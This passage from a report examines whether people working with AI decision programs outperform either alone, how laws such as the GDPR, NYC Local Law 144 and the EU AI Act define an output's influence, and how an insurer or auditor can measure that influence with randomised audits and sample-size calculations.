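Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern could arise simply because people tend to keep their own answers. At the average switching rates in the ten data sets mentioned earlier, the claims handler would get about 5 fewer claims right than the program. If the handler were the better judge instead, right on 20 claims that the program got wrong and wrong on 10 that it got right, the same switching rates would leave the handler less than 1 claim below their unaided score.

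Stubbornness can't explain the bird result, though. If people and the AI had made their errors independently, those average rates would have given an accuracy of about 81 percent, no better than people alone. People working with the AI reached 90 percent, so they must have been unusually good at spotting when it was right, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

The claims handler did worse than the program because more of the handler's overrides were wrong than right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that the same comparison of right and wrong overrides applies to anyone working with a more accurate machine, provided the person changes nothing when the two agree.

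They applied their theory to seven medical studies and found that doctors and AI together outperformed either alone in only three. In all three, the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. They describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in those four studies kept their own diagnosis in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

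About 85 percent of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list. On those tasks, the human-AI combination fell 0.27 short. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19 ahead, though that gain could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a reliable difference. The overall shortfall may not be stable, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

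Newer AI hasn't removed this shortfall, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results up to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Dropping outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Only 171 of those results, about 9 percent, included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the improvement. Smaller experiments also reported larger improvements over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results weren't published. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI, from a different company, found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but it checked only 30 papers.

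### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In the typical experiment, a person makes about 30 decisions in one sitting, without practice, and never finds out which were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this design makes people look worse at using AI than they are. Someone who never learns the answers has little chance of discovering where the AI is strong and where they are.

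They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case. They then compared results with and without this feedback. A positive number means that the combination beat the better of the two:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

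The bottom row is more striking. An explanation may sound convincing the first time, but someone who also sees the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. This may be partly why explanations had disappointing results in experiments that never revealed the answers.

The evidence is thin, though. The 0.30 comes from 24 results and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues found that the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis didn't reverse the pattern, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. One of the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues did so, but people could learn only the assistant's overall record, and to do better than the AI they have to learn which cases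 it gets wrong.

Most studies report only average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes early decisions with later ones made after some learning. These averages may understate what experienced users can do. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people came to side with a better AI over time when they had useful signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

A workplace may offer no such signals. Bail judges face the selective labels problem, and an insurer may never find out that a claim it paid was fraudulent. Where feedback is late, noisy or missing, staff may learn very little about when to follow a program, even after years of using it.

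### Changing who judges when

If people are poor at deciding when to take AI advice, an organisation can use a procedure that doesn't require them to decide. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each produce an answer independently. If the answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used.

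If all three make their errors independently, the accuracy of the result is easy to calculate. Suppose each handler is right 70 percent of the time and the program 80 percent:

- The first handler and the program are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of cases.
- Only the first handler is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent, and the second handler agrees in 70 percent of those, which adds 9.8.
- Only the program is right in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent, and the second handler agrees in 70 percent of those, which adds 16.8.

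The total is 82.6 percent, better than the program alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on the ten data sets, which include those of Lai and Tan and of Bansal and colleagues. Using only this existing data, they paired up people who had judged the same cases without advice and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. In all ten data sets, the tree was more accurate than people given the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45. In the five data sets where the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice, the least accurate people gained most.

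The tree works mainly because the second person is less attached to the first person's answer. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly adopted it only 34 percent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people defending their own right answer. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

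Those rates also show that errors weren't independent, since the second person tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Applied to the handler's 100 claims, the rates give about 79 right answers, compared with 75 for the average response to advice and 80 for the program. The tree narrows the gap with a more accurate program but may not close it.

This procedure also takes more work, because a second person had to judge between 22 and 49 percent of the cases, depending on the data set. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra human opinion rather than the change of order. A fairer test would give the same number of extra opinions to people who receive advice. An organisation could limit the cost by having junior staff judge first and experts judge only the disputed cases.

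The second person must also be reasonably competent. With explained AI advice, people did better than the tree in 3 of 16 comparisons, all from Lai and Tan's hotel-review study. The second person there was barely better than chance, so following the program would have been better.

Another option is to divide the work in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI. On average, the combination scored 0.22 higher than the better of the two alone, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to establish whether it did better. In the 2026 analysis, studies with some division of labour had better results, though they may have differed in other ways too.

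For example, if the insurer finds from its records that handlers are better on disputed car claims and the program is better on the rest, it can send those car claims to handlers, without showing them the program's answers, and let the program decide all the others. This gives 84 right answers, the most possible with this information, and no handler has to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

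## How can an auditor measure a system's influence?

An insurer that sends some claims to its handlers and the rest to its program knows who decided each one. But if handlers make the final decision on every claim after seeing the program's recommendation, the insurer can't tell from its records how many decisions the program changed. This can matter legally because some laws apply only when a machine's output has enough influence over a decision about a person.

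### What the law counts as influence

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. Who made the decision mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits most decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing.

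In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the prohibition on such decisions by treating the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision.

The Court relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as a decision because of how lenders behave. But the finding concerns how often lenders' decisions agree with the score, and agreement can be high even when the score doesn't shift any decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score. The score then accounts for only 5 refusals. The judgment doesn't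 address this possibility, so an auditor should report both the agreement and the shift.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must have the tools audited for bias and tell candidates about them at least 10 business days before use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the meaning of "substantially assist or replace" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The law now applies if an employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

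Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected to the proposed version of this rule. With most tools on the market, the software scores applicants and people then make the final decision, so the research institute feared that the law would not cover most employers who use these tools.

An employer's official weights may not show which criterion counts most. Suppose a company ranks applicants by a total that gives 40 percent weight to the interview mark, 30 percent to the program's score and 30 percent to an experience rating. Interviewers give nearly everyone similar marks, with a spread (standard deviation) of 5 points, while the program's scores have a spread of 20. A typical difference in interview marks then moves the total by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, while a typical difference in program scores moves it by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, three times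 as much despite the program's smaller official weight.

New York City has not strictly enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* warned companies to expect more aggressive investigations and advised them to list the hiring tools they use.

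California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. A business's technology doesn't meet this description if the human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A loan officer could meet all three conditions and still follow every recommendation. An auditor can check whether reviewers do the required analysis by looking at how long they spend on a case and whether they open the file.

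Under one of two relevant tests in the EU's AI Act, a provider (the company that supplies the system) can exempt certain systems from the rules for high-risk AI if they don't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this exemption depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, and a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role even if a human reviews it. Evidence that staff usually ignore the recommendations would therefore be unlikely to exempt the system. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

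The second test concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to enable them to override the output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because students in the flight simulator still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions after Skitka warned them it could fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias such as the setting in which people use the system. An auditor should test what overseers do when the system is wrong, in the place where they normally work.

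| Law | Influence that counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score | In force; judgment of 7 December 2023 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The output is the only criterion, the heaviest one, or overrules the others | Final rule in force since 5 July 2023 |
| California, automated decisions | The business uses the output without real human involvement | In force since 1 January 2026; businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
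| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system "materially influences" the outcome | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias and override the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |

None of these laws sets a numerical threshold. The two AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 14 unchanged. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

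### Setting up the audit

The laws set no numerical target, so the auditor has to decide what to measure, starting with one decision and one comparison. An insurer might compare how often handlers refuse claims with and without the program's answer on screen. To test a redesign, it would compare refusals with the old screen and the new one. A bank concerned about the SCHUFA judgment would compare how often loan officers refuse low-scoring applicants when the officers can see the score and when they can't.

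Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the measure, the groups to compare and the smallest change that would matter. Otherwise, the insurer could pick whichever figure looks best.

For every claim, the software should then record:

- the handler, the date and the version of the program
- the program's answer, even if the handler couldn't see it
- the handler's first judgement and confidence, if the audit collects them
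- the final decision, the time spent and the documents opened
- the correct answer, once investigators have established it.

Collecting first judgements takes time and can affect the final decision, so the insurer might ask for them on only a random tenth of claims. It would still need claims without a recommendation for comparison.

The software should choose at random which claims come without the program's answer. If supervisors choose, they may show the answer mostly on difficult claims. The screen should state that the answer is hidden for an audit, since a handler could take a blank space to mean that the program found nothing wrong. An insurer with enough staff could randomise handlers instead of claims, to limit how much seeing the program's answer on one claim affects a handler's decision on the next.

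An audit describes one version of a program over one period. Handlers may come to rely on the program more, the supplier may retrain it, and fraudsters may change their methods. The insurer could therefore keep hiding the program's answer on a small share of claims, compare the results every few months, and run a separate audit after each major update.

### When staff need to see the output

Hiding an output is hard to justify once there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm. When Grimon and Mills began their randomised trial, nobody knew whether the child-protection algorithm helped, so withholding it from some workers put no family at a known disadvantage. They found that the algorithm reduced child injuries, and an agency would now need a very strong reason to hide it for an audit. Hiding an output is also unacceptable if a safety rule requires staff to see it or if it warns of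 immediate danger.

An auditor can still estimate the influence of a recommendation that everyone has to see:

- A second employee judges the same case without the output, while the first sees it and makes the real decision. If the auditor assigns these roles at random, differences between employees should average out. The second employee may take less care, though, knowing that nobody will act on the answer.
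- Staff record a first judgement and see the output before making the final decision. This never deprives anyone of the output, but some of the changes could come from thinking twice.
- Offices that haven't started using the system begin on randomly chosen dates, so those still waiting serve as the comparison.

The auditor can also give staff closed cases for which investigators have established the right answer. Some should include a wrong recommendation, and others a problem the program failed to flag. This is the most direct check on whether overseers can resist automation bias. The program's own past mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, which staff may find easier to catch.

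Staff should know that the auditor uses test cases, but not which cases they are. If staff can recognise a test case, they will probably take more care with it than with their ordinary work. The software must also prevent a test decision from triggering a real payment or refusal.

A handful of test cases won't be enough for a precise estimate. If handlers accept 40 percent of 20 wrong recommendations, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. With 200 wrong recommendations, it falls to about 7 points.

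### How many cases?

Suppose handlers agree with the program on 70 percent of claims when they can't see its answer, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a rise to 80 percent when they can. Write p₁ for the first share and p₂ for the second. The number of claims needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the program had no influence, such a test would wrongly detect a change in either direction in 5 percent of audits. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much individual decisions vary. Filling in the numbers gives

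n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The insurer therefore needs about 290 claims with the answer hidden and 290 with it shown. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more claims, about 1,250 per group for a rise from 70 to 75 percent. For the rise from 69.9 to 75.5 percent in the Wisconsin bail trial, the formula gives about 990 cases per group, or 1,980 in total, and the trial had 1,891.

The formula assumes that each decision is independent of the others, but some handlers are stricter or more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in decisions comes from such differences between people. Suppose the insurer randomises whole handlers, each handler decides 20 claims, and the intraclass correlation is 0.05. The required number then increases by a factor of

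1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

This raises 290 to about 570 claims, or 29 handlers, in each group.

Adding handlers helps more than giving each one more claims. If each handler decided 200 claims, the factor would be 10.95, and the insurer would need about 3,200 claims from 16 handlers in each group. With fewer than about 15 handlers per group (290 × 0.05 = 14.5), no number of claims would be enough. If every handler instead works on both kinds of claim, most of the differences between handlers cancel out and the insurer needs closer to 290 claims per group, although habits can carry over from one claim to the next.

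An insurer that wants to hide fewer answers can run a longer audit. If it hides the answer on 10 percent of claims, it needs about 180 claims with the answer hidden and 1,610 with it shown. At 200 claims a month, the audit would take nine months, compared with three for an even split.

### Results by correctness and by group

Suppose the insurer audits 600 claims in each group, and investigators later determine which of the program's answers were right.

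| | Handlers agree, answer hidden | Handlers agree, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Program right (480 claims per group) | 80% | 87.5% |
| Program wrong (120 claims per group) | 30% | 50% |
| All 600 claims | 70% | 80% |

The program's answers raised agreement by 7.5 points when they were right and by 20 points when they were wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 78 to 80 percent, because the program was right four times as often as it was wrong. If we ignore differences between handlers, the margin of error is about 12 points for the 20-point rise and about 5 points for the change in accuracy. The audit therefore found that wrong answers mislead handlers, but it didn't establish whether the program helps overall.

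To avoid the selective labels problem, investigators need to establish the right answer for every claim in the audit or for a random sample of them, including claims the insurer paid without question.

The auditor should make the same comparison for each affected group, such as claimants from different districts. A bias audit of the program's scores can't detect whether handlers are more likely to follow its advice to refuse a claim when the claimant comes from certain districts.

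Comparing groups requires a much larger sample. Suppose two districts each account for half the claims, and the auditor wants to detect a difference between them as large as the program's overall effect. Each district's estimate uses half as many claims, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The audit therefore needs about four times as many claims, roughly 1,160 per group instead of 290. In a smaller audit, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that handlers treat the districts alike.

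### Reading an override rate

Courts and companies often have only an override rate. Here are three insurers whose handlers all override their programs on 5 percent of claims:

| | Override rate | Disagreement with answer hidden | Accuracy with answer hidden | Accuracy with answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer | 5% | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| Second insurer | 5% | 30% | 72% | 93% |
| Third insurer | 5% | 30% | 85% | 74% |

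The first insurer's program has almost no measurable influence, because its handlers would have reached nearly the same answers alone. The other two programs influence decisions a great deal, improving them at the second insurer and making them worse at the third. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that staff defer to a program, or that the program is good. A court that asked only how often decisions match the output couldn't tell the three insurers apart.

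A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 12 to 5 percent in a year, handlers may have stopped checking the recommendations, the supplier may have improved the program, or the insurer may have received more easy claims. To rule out the last two explanations, the auditor can give handlers the same test cases with the same recommendations in both years.

A high override rate doesn't prove that a program lacks influence either. If staff use a score mainly to decide what to look into, as the child-protection workers seem to have done, an auditor may learn more from the time they spend and the documents they open than from how often they agree with the score.

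### What to change

The results can suggest where to start, although several causes may produce the same figures.

| Finding | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Handlers accept wrong answers that they could have caught from the file, even when they have time to read it | Display: put the relevant evidence next to the answer |
| Handlers override right answers about as often as wrong ones | Training: practise on past claims, with the correct answer after each |
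| Handlers approve answers without opening the file, or override less when they are busy | Workflow: allow more time, send fewer recommendations, and make overriding no more work than accepting |
| Handlers follow equally accurate advice more often for one group of claimants | Training and workflow: have a second person review decisions without seeing which group the claimant belongs to |
| The program's mistakes fall mainly on one group or one type of claim | Model: correct it, or stop using it for those claims |

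Test cases can help separate these causes. If handlers catch the program's mistakes in a quiet room but miss the same kinds of mistake at their desks, they probably have the skill but lack the time. If they miss them in both places, more time alone is unlikely to help. If experienced investigators miss them too, the insurer should look first at the model.

Any of these changes might fail, so the insurer should test each one as it tested the program, by giving the new version to a random share of handlers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes the researcher Ben Green's proposal to require institutions to justify and evaluate an AI system instead of relying on individual overseers to catch its mistakes. Under such a rule, the third insurer would have to stop showing its program's answers until a new version no longer made its handlers less accurate.
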